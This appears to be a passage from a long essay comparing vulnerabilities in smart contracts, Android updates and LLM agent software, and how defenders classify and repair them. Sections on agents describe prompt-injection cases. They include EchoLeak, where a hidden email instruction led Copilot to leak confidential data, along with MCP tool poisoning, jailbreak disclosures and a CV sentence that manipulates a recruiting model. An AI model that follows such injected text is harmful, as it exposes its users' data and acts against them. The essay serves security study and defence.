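| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing logic or checks in the code | 24 percent | 21 percent |
| Manipulation of a price on the blockchain | 15 percent | 9 percent |
| Stolen key or wallet | 12 percent | 7 percent |
| Reentrancy | 7 percent | 72 percent |
| Front-running | 1 percent | 28 percent |
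| Integer overflow | None | 49 percent |

Price manipulation was twice as common as reentrancy, but researchers gave it an eighth as much attention. Missing checks, an ordinary mistake, were more common than either. The BeautyChain overflow happened eight days before the period began, which partly explains the last row.

The figure for front-running greatly understates how often it happens. Zhou and colleagues took their incidents from three public lists of attacks, which rarely include a trader who paid somewhat too much because a bot traded first. Front-running can cost many people a little each without anyone reporting an incident.

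Price manipulation is still near the top of more recent rankings. According to the audit firm Zealynx, OWASP's Smart Contract Top 10 for 2026, which draws on incidents from 2025, ranks price oracle manipulation third and attacks using flash loans fourth. These categories overlap, since a flash loan supplies money but the attacker still needs another weakness to exploit. Access control ranks first, business logic second, reentrancy eighth and integer overflow ninth. According to *owasp top10 2026*, an unsigned summary, the list is based on 122 incidents and about 905 million dollars in losses from contracts alone.

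The Bybit theft, which was not caused by a contract flaw, cost considerably more than all 122 combined. According to a press release on CyberNewswire (2026), OWASP added a separate list of 15 operational and other routes of attack because some of the largest losses of 2025 came from such attacks.

Thefts in 2026 were even more lopsided. On 30 October, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, reported losing around 6.3 billion dollars. Its first investigation pointed to a software engineer's laptop, which may have given the attackers access to the systems that approve withdrawals (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). *Where Binance's $6.3 billion breach ranks in crypto's biggest hacks and heists* (Banerjee, Reggiori Wilkes and colleagues, 2026) called it the biggest crypto heist ever and reported that Binance had so far located about 3 billion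 dollars of the stolen money.

CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that the security firm PeckShield counted losses of 6.48 billion dollars in October and 268.8 million in November. Binance therefore accounted for nearly all of October's losses. Rivas (2026) reports in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* that another firm, CertiK, found almost the same total for November and attributed 207.6 million dollars of it to eleven wallet breaches. Stolen access currently causes far larger financial losses than manipulated prices. But a single theft can make up most of a year's total, so these figures are a poor guide to the flaws a new lending contract is likely to have.

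### What the code scanners missed

Most security tools for smart contracts look for mistakes in code. Of the 29 tools that Zhou and colleagues examined, 26 dealt with code and 15 with the design of financial services. Each of those 15 addressed, on average, only 6 percent of the design-related types of incident. The researchers knew of just two tools that could detect manipulated prices. One recognised past attacks, and the other could find new ones in real time, but only after people had modelled each service by hand.

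A larger review suggests that the gap remained. Iuliano and Di Nucci (2024), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks*, collected 219 tools from 222 studies. Together, the tools addressed 79 of the 192 vulnerabilities in the review's list. Existing static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, could not detect price oracle manipulation because, according to the review, this requires understanding what the contract means. A scanner can find a line that reads a number from another contract, but identifying the line as dangerous requires knowing that the number is a price and how easily someone could change it.

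Wei and colleagues cite a comparison of five leading tools in which the tools could have prevented only 8 percent of the attacks studied.

Tools have long been able to warn when a contract's result depends on the order of transactions, but Daian and colleagues point out that this is true of virtually every contract and usually harmless. Such warnings led to few practical protections. Hedayatnia and colleagues still classify order dependence by the structure of the program, alongside reentrancy. This classification can help when a contract handles commitments carelessly, but a trading pool has to change its price after each trade, so no fix to its code could make the order irrelevant.

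Human auditors may do better. Among the DeFi services that Zhou and colleagues could match with audit records, attackers had hit 4 percent of the audited ones and 15 percent of the unaudited ones. This is a rough comparison based on 56 attacked services, and projects that pay for audits may be more careful in other ways.

In 56 percent of the incidents, defenders also had some time to respond, because the attackers published their own contract in one transaction and used it in a later one. For attacks on the design of a service, the gap averaged about an hour. A monitoring tool could in principle have analysed the new contract during that time, but Zhou and colleagues knew of none that did.

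### Old tricks from the stock market

Whether these flaws were new depends on where one looks for precedents. Daian and colleagues took their title from *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's book about high-speed trading on Wall Street. A classic abuse there is front-running, in which a broker who knows that a client is about to place a large order trades first. This is often illegal in regulated markets and has led to prosecutions. Reacting quickly to public news, by contrast, is legal, and trading firms spend billions on faster connections to do it.

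Ethereum's bots trade on other people's pending orders, as a dishonest broker might, but anyone can see those orders, so no broker has betrayed a client. The comparison with brokers can therefore mislead a designer into looking for an insider to exclude, when the problem is that the orders are public and places in the queue are for sale.

Price manipulation also has useful precedents. Futures exchanges often calculate a day's official price from trades over a closing period, so that one large last-minute trade can't set it alone. A designer who knew this would have hesitated to value loans using a pool's latest quote. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may look more like market manipulation than conventional software flaws. Qin and colleagues call the people behind the February 2020 trades "talented traders" in one passage and attackers elsewhere.

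Equivalents to flash loans are harder to find in traditional finance. Qin and colleagues point out that traditional lenders always face some risk of default, however small or short the loan. A stock market manipulator therefore needs money or a lender willing to take that risk, which somewhat limits manipulation.

Front-running and price manipulation are both new compared with attacks on web applications, since a website has no public queue with places for sale and no market price that visitors can move by trading with it. Compared with finance, front-running is recurring, and price manipulation is worse because flash loans make the money so easy to get. A defender who consulted only a catalogue of software weaknesses would have missed the most relevant experience, which comes from finance.

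Some financial safeguards are also difficult to copy. Regulators can identify a broker and take away their licence, but an Ethereum account may have no name attached. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too far, and many DeFi services have a similar emergency pause. But a pause that depends on a person noticing trouble is too slow to stop an attack that finishes in one transaction. Of the 87 attacked services that had an emergency pause, 51 used it within 48 hours, and only one did so within the first hour.

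## Fixing flaws after release

An emergency pause only provides time to repair the flaw. The advice to find and patch flaws doesn't suit every platform, because it depends on a program's developers being able to change the copies in use.

The bank can do this with its website. Its programmers correct the code on the server, and customers get the new version on their next visit without having to install anything. (Software that many site owners install for themselves, such as the add-ons in MITRE's records, still has to be repaired one site at a time.)

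### Quick apps and slow phones

On desktop computers, the maker of the operating system sent out its own updates, while users had to update most other programs one by one. In a 2016 survey, Acar and colleagues found the reverse on Android. The app store delivered corrected apps quickly, but corrections to the operating system had to pass through several companies. Phone makers and network operators had customised Android and had to manage the updates themselves, and many phones got no system updates.

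Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, measured the effect on 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app. They checked each device's Android version, day by day, against 11 critical flaws, and classed the device in one of three ways:

- "insecure" if its version had a known flaw and it had received no update that might have fixed it
- "maybe secure" if its version had a known flaw but a later update might have included the fix
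- "secure" if its version had none of the known flaws

The study is best known for its finding that, on average between July 2011 and July 2015, 87.7 percent of Android devices were exposed to at least one of these flaws. That figure leaves out all the devices classed as "maybe secure", an exclusion the paper's abstract omits. If most of those devices had received the fix, the true share was lower.

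Other choices probably made the estimate too low. The researchers counted only flaws that affected every make of Android device, and the devices in their sample ran somewhat newer versions of Android than the phones that connected to Google's store. The estimate does not measure how many phones were attacked.

Android devices received 1.26 updates a year on average. Thomas and colleagues attributed the slow updates mainly to manufacturers. Once a new version appeared on one phone of a given model, it reached half the phones of that model within 30 days, so users and network operators could evidently act quickly once an update was available. A new version took 350 days to reach half of all Android devices. Google's own Nexus devices scored 5.17 out of 10 for security, compared with 2.87 for Android as a whole.

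Some fixes also required app developers to change their apps. One flaw let an attacker on the network misuse the bridge between web content and an app's own code. Google released a fix in December 2012, but it broke compatibility with existing software and required changes to both the phone's operating system and the app. In June 2015, 25.7 percent of the phones connecting to Google's store were still vulnerable.

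### What changed after 2015

Google now publishes regular security bulletins, and each phone carries a date that shows which fixes it has. Since Android 10, Google has also been able to update some parts of the system directly through its store services, without waiting for the manufacturer. There were 25 such parts when Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024), in *50 Shades of Support*, studied about 367,000 update records for 599 devices. (The lead author is not the Acar of the 2016 survey.)

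By their figures, the remaining updates are slow because Samsung would have had to prepare roughly 20,000 variations of each one. It sold 402 devices in about 1,400 models, through 109 network operators in 97 countries. Delays averaged about 24 days for phones with monthly support but reached 41 and 63 days for phones on less frequent schedules, and 300 days for some phones that were still supported.

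Device drivers, the programs that operate a phone's chips, remain a weak point. Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues (2025), in *The Doom of Device Drivers*, examined the system software of 131 recent Android devices from seven manufacturers. In December 2024, 59.1 percent of the devices were vulnerable to highly critical flaws that already had a fix, in drivers that an ordinary app could reach. Manufacturers mostly dealt with such flaws by releasing new phones. The 59.1 percent can't be compared directly with the 87.7 percent because it covers different flaws, a single date and only recent devices. Even so, buying a new phone did not guarantee having the known fixes.

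In 2025 Google reduced the monthly work for Android manufacturers by limiting its monthly bulletins to flaws it considers high-risk. Most other fixes now wait for a larger quarterly release. The July 2025 bulletin listed no flaws and the September one listed 119, according to heise online's *Bad news for custom ROMs*. Android Authority points out that there can be flaws to fix even when a bulletin is empty, and Samsung and Qualcomm both listed flaws of their own that July. Manufacturers may deliver urgent fixes sooner this way, but users wait longer for the rest.

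Since June 2025, the European Union has required makers of phones sold there to provide system updates for at least five years after they sell the last unit of a model (European Commission, 2025). The rule will take years to affect most phones in use. *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026) reports that 43.6 percent of active Android devices still ran Android 13 or older in October 2026. Some of these devices may have received security fixes without moving to a newer version, so the figure is a better measure of how old their software is than of how exposed they are to known flaws.

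### Contracts that nobody could correct

Android phones were slow to get repairs, but a flawed smart contract often couldn't be repaired at all. Ethereum originally had no built-in way to replace a contract's code. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this was meant to remove the need to trust a central party. For example, if Alice reads a savings contract's code before depositing her ether, she doesn't have to trust its author, because the author can't change the code afterwards.

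An author who found a mistake in a contract could publish a corrected version at a new address and copy everyone's balances into it. But users, exchanges and other contracts had to switch to the new address, and the flawed contract kept running, so anyone who missed the announcement could still use it. Li and colleagues found tokens from abandoned contracts still listed on exchanges.

Parity Technologies, which made free wallet software, ran into this problem in November 2017. That July, thieves had stolen more than $30 million in ether through a flaw in its wallets, and Parity published corrected code the next day. Each new wallet was a small contract that relied on one shared library, itself a contract, for essential functions such as making payments. According to Proskauer (2017), a law firm's account of the case, Parity never ran the library's set-up function, so anyone else could run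 it and become the library's owner.

A GitHub user pointed this out in August and recommended running the function. According to Parity's own report, quoted by Sophos, the company treated the advice as a suggested improvement and planned to include a change in a later regular update. The library was already in use and the repair needed only one call to an existing function, so waiting was harder to justify than it might have been for a small change to a website.

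On 6 November a user known as devops199 made that call, became the library's owner and then used another function to destroy it. This froze 513,774 ether in 587 wallets. The owners still had their keys, but their wallets no longer had code that could make a payment, and Parity had given them no way to switch to another library. Vice reported early estimates of just under 300 million dollars for the loss, close to the 280 million given by Mavridou and colleagues, while Parity reported a figure closer to 150 million.

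All the Parity wallets depended on one copy of the code, as a bank's online customers depend on one server. But nobody could replace that copy when it failed, whereas a bank can update its server.

Restoring the library would have taken another hard fork, like the one after The DAO theft. Bitcoinist reports that the community rejected this in a week-long vote. *EIP-XXXX*, a later proposal to restore the library, says the ether has been irrecoverable since and stresses that most people affected had no part in the mistake.

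### A replaceable program behind a fixed address

Developers can get around the ban on changing code by splitting a contract in two. The usual method, an upgradeable proxy, would work like this for Alice's savings:

1. Alice deposits her ether in the proxy, a contract that holds the money and the customers' records. It also stores the address of a second contract, which contains the program.
2. When she asks to withdraw, the proxy runs the second contract's code on its own records.
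3. If the developers find a flaw, they publish a corrected program as a new contract.
4. An administrator changes the address stored in the proxy. Alice's balance stays where it was, and she keeps using the same address.

Whoever controls step 4 can also install a program that sends them all the money. The Bybit thieves used this kind of power by getting the signers to approve a replacement for the wallet's program. *Bridging Immutability with Flexibility* (2025) warns that upgrade schemes often rely on a single party and proposes that stakeholders vote on each change. A vote gives Alice time to inspect the new program and withdraw her money if she doesn't like it. But it also delays urgent repairs, and the published correction may show attackers where the flaw is.

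It is unclear how common upgradeable contracts are. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classed 3 percent of 44 million contracts as upgradeable proxies. Li and colleagues used a different method and also looked for designs other than proxies, but found only 91,959 upgradeable contracts among about 60 million, or 0.15 percent. Both studies counted contracts, not the money in them, so neither shows how much money depends on an administrator.

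Upgrade functions can also have flaws. Li and colleagues found 15 contracts that might let anyone replace the program, and another 118 that could disable upgradeable contracts permanently. One cause was a developer setting up the proxy but forgetting to set up the program behind it, nearly the same mistake Parity made. Ethereum made that outcome much harder to repeat in March 2024, when it changed the instruction that destroyed Parity's library so that it deletes a contract's code only if the same transaction created the contract.

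### Who may stop a contract

A pause is a simpler power than an upgrade, but it raises the same question of whom to trust with it. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents on blockchains and examined 52 interventions in detail. They treat the choice of an emergency power as a trade-off between three harms: users lose some trust in the service as soon as the power exists, thieves keep taking money until someone uses it, and using it disrupts innocent customers.

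| Who could intervene | Cases | Usual time to contain the incident | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0 percent |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4 percent |
| A general vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8 percent |

Voting is the slowest method and has the highest success rate, but most of the five votes were about recovering money after the emergency, often when someone had already frozen it. Their success therefore doesn't show that voting is a good way to stop a theft. With so few cases, the table is better evidence about speed than about which arrangement saves the most money.

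A theft from the exchange Balancer in November 2025 gives a more direct comparison. Balancer's administrators could pause each pool only for a limited period, so that eventually nobody would control it. That period had expired for one group of pools, and nobody could stop the theft from them, but the team could still pause a newer group and contain the loss there.

Some blockchains have powers over everything that runs on them, such as the power to freeze funds. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. These powers can save stolen money, but they require users to trust an administrator again, which smart contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

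### Three kinds of repair for an agent

Developers can usually repair the software around an agent's model as they would any other software. Fixing the flaw in plugin pinning, for example, required adding a missing check, which a developer can test by supplying the wrong file. An agent installed on someone's computer can still go unpatched, as a phone can, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers can repair it for everyone at once.

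Another kind of repair blocks one way that injected text can do harm. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and put some of that material into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded the address without the employee clicking on anything, which sent the information to the attacker.

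Several protections had to fail for the attack to work, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on which outside addresses the answer could load. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers. It also listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. People traditionally used such entries to find out what to update, but this one served mainly to inform customers of a risk that Microsoft had already removed.

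The repair stopped that leak, but Copilot still has to read emails from strangers, and another way of getting data out would need its own repair. Perplexity needed more than one attempt to fix Comet.

The remaining flaw is the model's tendency to follow injected text, and nobody knows a complete fix. The NCSC's David C doubts that there will ever be one. Retraining can make successful attacks much rarer, but it doesn't correct a specific line of code, so calling the model "patched" is misleading. It is more accurate to state which attacks the testers used, how often those attacks succeeded and how hard the testers tried.

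How fast an improved model reaches users depends on where it runs. A company can replace a model on its own servers for every user, although customers who have built products around the old model's behaviour may want to keep using the old one. When a developer publishes a model for download, old copies stay in use until their owners replace them.

### Reporting a flaw that has no final fix

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the details then become public. This works well for a website. On Android, publishing a fix can alert attackers to a flaw that many phones will still have for months. If a smart contract can't be changed, a repair may be impossible, which is why The DAO's volunteers used the flaw themselves.

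CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies coordinate vulnerability reports, published *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* in 2024. A basic difficulty with AI reports is deciding whether a behaviour is a vulnerability. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as something that allows a violation of a written or implied security policy. A bank's website clearly breaks such a policy if it shows one customer another's balance. It is less clear which policy a model breaks when it follows an instruction in a document, because users often want it to do that.

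One report can also concern many companies. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaking methods that worked on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others. A faulty library can also affect many ordinary software products, but its maker can write one fix for all of them. For the jailbreaks, each company had to adjust its own model or the filters around it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to send a report to every company it may affect. The last proposal suits flaws in a model's behaviour particularly well, because a researcher who finds one in a single product can't easily tell which other companies' products have it.

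Companies' reward programmes cover different kinds of problems. Google's programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product take harmful actions in a user's account or leak private data. It excludes jailbreaks and objectionable output, which Google asks people to report through the product. The programme therefore rewards researchers for finding attack paths that Google can close, such as the kind EchoLeak used, and leaves the model's general tendencies to its developers.

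OpenAI refused a report from Roesner and Kohlbrenner that did not include a full prompt injection, which shows a drawback of asking for a complete attack. In a conventional program, a missing access check would usually be worth fixing before anyone demonstrated a theft.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate reward programme for safety problems. It accepts reports of injected text that takes over a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Some threshold makes sense, because a model may behave differently each time and the company has to reproduce the problem. But an attack that works one time in ten falls below this threshold and would still be very useful to someone who can send the same email to a thousand people.

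## Counting old and new flaws in agent software

Public records of reported flaws are also the main evidence on whether agent software has old kinds of flaws or new ones. Several research groups have counted these records since 2025, and their results seem to conflict, mostly because each group counted something different.

### Familiar mistakes in the code

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "mcp", and found 295. Each advisory is a public notice that names the affected package and versions, rates the severity and gives the CWE number of the weakness.

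Code injection appeared 24 times, command injection and unsafe deserialization 22 times each, cross-site scripting 19 times and SQL injection 11 times. Deserialization turns a stored file or a message back into working objects. If a program does this carelessly, whoever supplied the data, such as a model file from a stranger, can make the program run their code. The advisories contained 99 different CWE numbers, and the researchers found no weakness in the code that was specific to language models.

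The researchers also checked what the affected packages did, and found that 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages that had little to do with language models. They drew 100 at random from the other 260 and labelled them a second time, using OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Unlike CWE, which describes what is wrong with the code, that list describes how a whole system can fail.

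| OWASP risk | What it means | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A flawed or compromised model, data source, tool or software component | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more permissions or autonomy than is safe | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour beyond its intended limits | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | The system exposes private data | 17 |
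| Unbounded consumption | Someone can use up computing resources or money | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |

The remaining risks appeared in eight advisories or fewer, and 37 advisories had more than one label.

The supply chain figure is a poor measure of novelty. A flaw in a library is a supply chain risk for everyone who builds on it, so the label fits most kinds of mistake in shared code. Excessive agency is mainly a breach of least privilege. The prompt injection figure is more informative, because 10 of those 18 advisories also had the label for excessive agency, and 10 had the one for improper output handling. In a typical chain, an attacker's text influences the values that the model gives to a tool. The software passes those values on without checking them, and the tool runs them as a command, which is ordinary command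 injection.

### Flaws that need the model to act

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asked whether an attacker could exploit each flaw without the model doing anything. For example, Transformers, a widely used library for language models, had a flaw in how it loaded one type of model file. A crafted file could run an attacker's code before the model had produced any text. Ma and colleagues treat this as a conventional flaw in software for language models.

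The study took 230 open-source components from huntr, a site that pays people to report flaws in AI software, and collected the matching records from three public databases. Removing duplicates left 2,888 flaws. Five security researchers examined the records and traced how an attack would work. They judged 2,772 of the flaws unrelated to language models. The other 116 included 41 that could be exploited only through something the model did.

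Those 41 are 1.4 percent of all the flaws but 35 percent of the ones related to language models. The second figure is more relevant to an agent developer, because the first covers all the software that AI projects are built from, much of which would have the same flaws if language models didn't exist. Both figures may be slightly low, because the researchers left doubtful cases out of the 41.

Ma and colleagues also report that only 11 of 1,229 flaws in another dataset depended on the language model. That dataset goes back to 2008, before language model agents existed.

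They sorted the 41 flaws by what happened to the model's output.

| Category | How the attack works | Flaws | Most repaired by any one tool and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | The software runs code or a formula that the model wrote | 20 | 15 |
| Generated queries | The software sends the model's query to a database | 7 | 2 |
| Agent actions | The model chooses a tool, or the values for one, and the tool does something privileged | 7 | 2 |
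| Displayed output | The software shows the model's output as web content, including any script in it | 4 | 1 |
| Parsed output | Other software interprets the model's output in an unsafe way | 3 | 3 |

Of the 41 flaws, 51.2 percent were rated critical. The share may be this high because, as the table shows, 34 of them let an attacker control code, a database query or a privileged action. But the databases probably favour such cases, since nobody is likely to file a record when hidden text merely leads a model to recommend the wrong candidate for a job. The 51.2 percent is therefore not a reliable measure of how severe prompt injection is in general.

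### Repairs in the wrong place

The last column of the table comes from a test of automated repair. Ma and colleagues combined five repair tools with four language models and asked each of the 20 pairings to fix the flaws. A repair counted only if it stopped every test attack and left the software's normal functions working. On average, the pairings fixed 25.8 percent of the flaws that needed the model and 36.6 percent of the 75 other flaws in software for language models. Every pairing did worse on the first group, though the difference was small for the most successful one, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex (53.7 percent against 56.0). Stronger models have come out since, so the absolute rates are probably out of date.

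LlamaIndex, a framework that can have a model write database queries, shows a typical failure. An attacker could get the model to write a query that created files on the computer. The repair tool blocked any query that contained a dangerous word, including harmless queries that happened to contain "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous operation, however the query was worded. This resembles the advice to give the library's model an account that can only read the list of books.

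In another case, a chat program displayed the model's output as web content without cleaning it. The repair tool added cleaning to the usual route to the screen, but messages that took another route were still displayed uncleaned. The developers put the cleaning at the final step before display, which every message had to pass through.

In both cases the correct repair is conventional and works even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. The tests fed the software fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model, so they measured whether the surrounding code was safe, not whether the model could resist an injection.

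The correct repairs were also longer for the flaws that needed the model, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others. Some of the difference in success may have other causes. The odds of repairing a flaw that needed the model were 0.58 times the odds for the others before any adjustment, and 0.78 times after the researchers adjusted for the tool, programming language, severity and year together.

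### Two percentages from one study of MCP servers

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) searched code for flaws instead of relying on reports. They collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers and reported that 7.2 percent had general security flaws and 5.5 percent showed tool poisoning, meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description. Neither percentage was calculated from all 1,899 servers.

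The researchers first dropped every server with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, which left 583. SonarQube, a standard code scanner, found general flaws in 42 of them, or 7.2 percent. Searching for tool poisoning required a different scanner and meant installing and running each server, so the researchers drew a random sample of 83 and managed to scan 73. They found tool poisoning in four, or 5.5 percent. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent.

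The scanner also flagged only potential cases of tool poisoning, and Kraishan's later word search found none in a much larger set of servers. Even so, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeats both percentages as results from an examination of 1,899 servers.

Hasan and colleagues' study shows that MCP servers have an unusual mix of old flaws. They matched all eight patterns that SonarQube found to existing CWE numbers, and the most common was a password or access key left in the code. A few servers had faulty certificate checks, the same failure that Georgiev and colleagues found outside the browser in 2012. Hasan and colleagues conclude that MCP servers have distinctive flaws, because only three of the eight patterns "overlap" with traditional software. But they compared the patterns with lists of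 the most common flaws in other kinds of software, and an old flaw can be missing from such a list.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found a different mix among reported flaws in MCP software. A search of the public catalogue of vulnerabilities returned 119 records, many about unrelated things that share the abbreviation MCP, such as parts of computer chips. After these were excluded, 24 real cases remained, dating from January 2025 to February 2026. Command injection, path traversal (getting a program to open files outside its permitted folder) and remote code execution made up 16 of the 24. None of the three was among the eight patterns from SonarQube. A scanner finds the mistakes it has rules for, while people who report flaws tend to look for ones that let an attacker do serious damage.

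Two of the 24 flaws let a hostile web page use DNS rebinding, an old trick for getting around the same-origin policy, to reach an MCP server running on the visitor's computer.

Kraishan describes MCP servers as having weaknesses that are "mundane". On the evidence of both studies, that is a fair description of their code.

### What a CWE number leaves out

Langroid is a framework for building agents. One of its agents answers questions about a set of documents. For each question, the agent writes a plan that can include a formula, which Langroid evaluated as code. An attacker could get the agent to write a harmful formula, and Langroid would then run it, possibly giving the attacker control of the computer.

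This is a code injection flaw, CWE-94, because the program runs untrusted text as code. It would have the same number if Langroid had run whatever visitors typed into a formula box. The number classifies the fault in the code, but doesn't show that the attacker reached it by manipulating a model's output.

Shifat and colleagues make the same point with an advisory for spacy-llm, a package that builds prompts from templates. The advisory is also classified as CWE-94, and they say the attack works through the templates and text generated by the model. This example is less clear than the Langroid one, because a malicious template can often run code while the software is building the prompt, before any model reads it. But someone who saw only the CWE numbers couldn't tell which of the two attacks needed a model.

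Some flaws can be exploited either through the model or without it. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, which tracks changes to code, passed some values to Git's command line without cleaning them. He and colleagues explain that an attacker could supply a harmful value by controlling the program that called the server, or by using prompt injection to influence the model that chose the value. Because the flaw doesn't need the model, a count like Ma and colleagues' would leave it out. Yet prompt injection may be more practical for an outsider, who only has to get the agent to read some text.

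### The catalogue's entry for prompts

In 2024 the CWE Program added prompt injection as an example under command injection, and that November it gave prompt injection its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*. The entry covers software that builds prompts in such a way that the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. CWE still classes it as a type of command injection, which is close to the comparison that the NCSC's David C calls dangerous.

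The entry also says that it may not fit indirect prompt injection, the form that matters most for agents, because the root cause "might be a different weakness". Someone who knows about the new entry may therefore still reasonably choose another number.

Few vulnerability records use this entry. In August 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 19. Some clearly fit the entry, such as a GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private report. Others may be mistakes. The tracker vuln.today, on its own page of the same name, lists a flaw in how a Johnson Controls installer finds its files, which seems to have nothing to do with prompts.

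In April 2026 MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contained just four entries, with a note that it is still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. In October, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of MITRE's weakness catalogue brought the total to 956 weaknesses and let entries record the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises. That should help future counts, but older records will keep their numbers unless someone revises them.

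### Flaws that never reach the databases

Many flaws have no official record to label. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) assembled 53 flaws in open-source MCP servers. Of these, 35 were in the US government's vulnerability database, and the other 18 were found only by reading the problem reports on the projects' own pages. A count based on official records would therefore have missed about a third of the flaws, even though the code and the reports were public.

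The gap is probably larger for hosted services. Microsoft published a record for EchoLeak, but another company that had already repaired its servers might see little reason to publish one. If a company rejects a report, as OpenAI did with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's, there may be no record. Shifat and colleagues counted advisories for open-source packages, so their figures leave out flaws in products such as Copilot and Comet, where some of the clearest cases of prompt injection occurred.

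Counting research papers gives almost the opposite picture. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66 percent dealt with prompt injection, jailbreaking and other attacks on the model's input, while 4.7 percent dealt with tool misuse, code injection and other flaws in the agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues consider this a poor match for the real risks. Smart contract researchers gave similarly heavy attention to reentrancy, but agent software has no good list of incidents to compare the papers with. Advisories are a weak substitute because they leave out many of the flaws that those papers study.

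### Testing for a new class

Shifat and colleagues were likely from the start to find no new class of flaw, because they sorted flaws using CWE, a catalogue of known weaknesses. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), an audit of the labels in the US database, counted 842 CWE entries that people could assign to a vulnerability. Whoever files a record has to pick from that list or leave the weakness unspecified.

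The finding is still useful because it shows that most published flaws in this software come from a faulty line of code that a programmer can fix by a known method. A team building an agent would therefore be unwise to neglect ordinary code review. But the finding can't rule out new kinds of flaws in agents, because those may not come from a faulty line.

In the recruiter's system, for example, a sentence hidden in a CV raises the candidate's score, although the program has no unsafe query or unchecked command and works as its author intended. Even Ma and colleagues' 41 flaws include nothing like this, because each came with a patch that the researchers could test. Their dataset shows how a manipulated model can trigger an old kind of flaw, but not how often a manipulated model causes harm without one.

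The counts also can't show whether a recurring flaw has worsened. Twenty-two cases of command injection prove that the flaw came back. Judging whether it is worse in agents would require comparing how easily attackers can reach it, and how much damage they can do with it, in agents and in other software. The high share of critical ratings among Ma and colleagues' 41 flaws suggests that flaws have worsened, but that group is small and selective.

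A more informative record would include the CWE number, whether the attack required the model to act, and whether correcting the code removes the problem. Langroid's flaw would then count as an old weakness that can be reached in a new way, and the recruiter's problem as a failure that changes to the code cannot completely fix. GitHub's advisories have no field for the model's part in an attack, so Ma and colleagues needed five people to work it out by hand.

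## How analogies guided and misled defenders

When a vulnerability record classes Langroid's flaw as code injection, programmers can look to a known repair, which is to stop running untrusted text as code. Defenders often compare new problems with old ones, and usually they should, since someone has already found out what works. But separate fields for instructions and input did little to protect GPT-3, and a copy of Java's lock would have let The DAO's attacker re-enter the contract. Research on how people reason by analogy helps explain such failures.

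### What an analogy carries over

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (planets revolve around the sun). Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system matches the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, then carries over the relations but not the attributes. They infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

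People also leave some relations out of an analogy. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people apply only the difference in mass to the atom. Gentner attributes this to mass being part of a connected system with attraction and orbits, where changing one affects the others, while temperature plays no part in it. People prefer to carry over whole systems of this kind, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The connections are often causal, as when attraction keeps a planet in its orbit.

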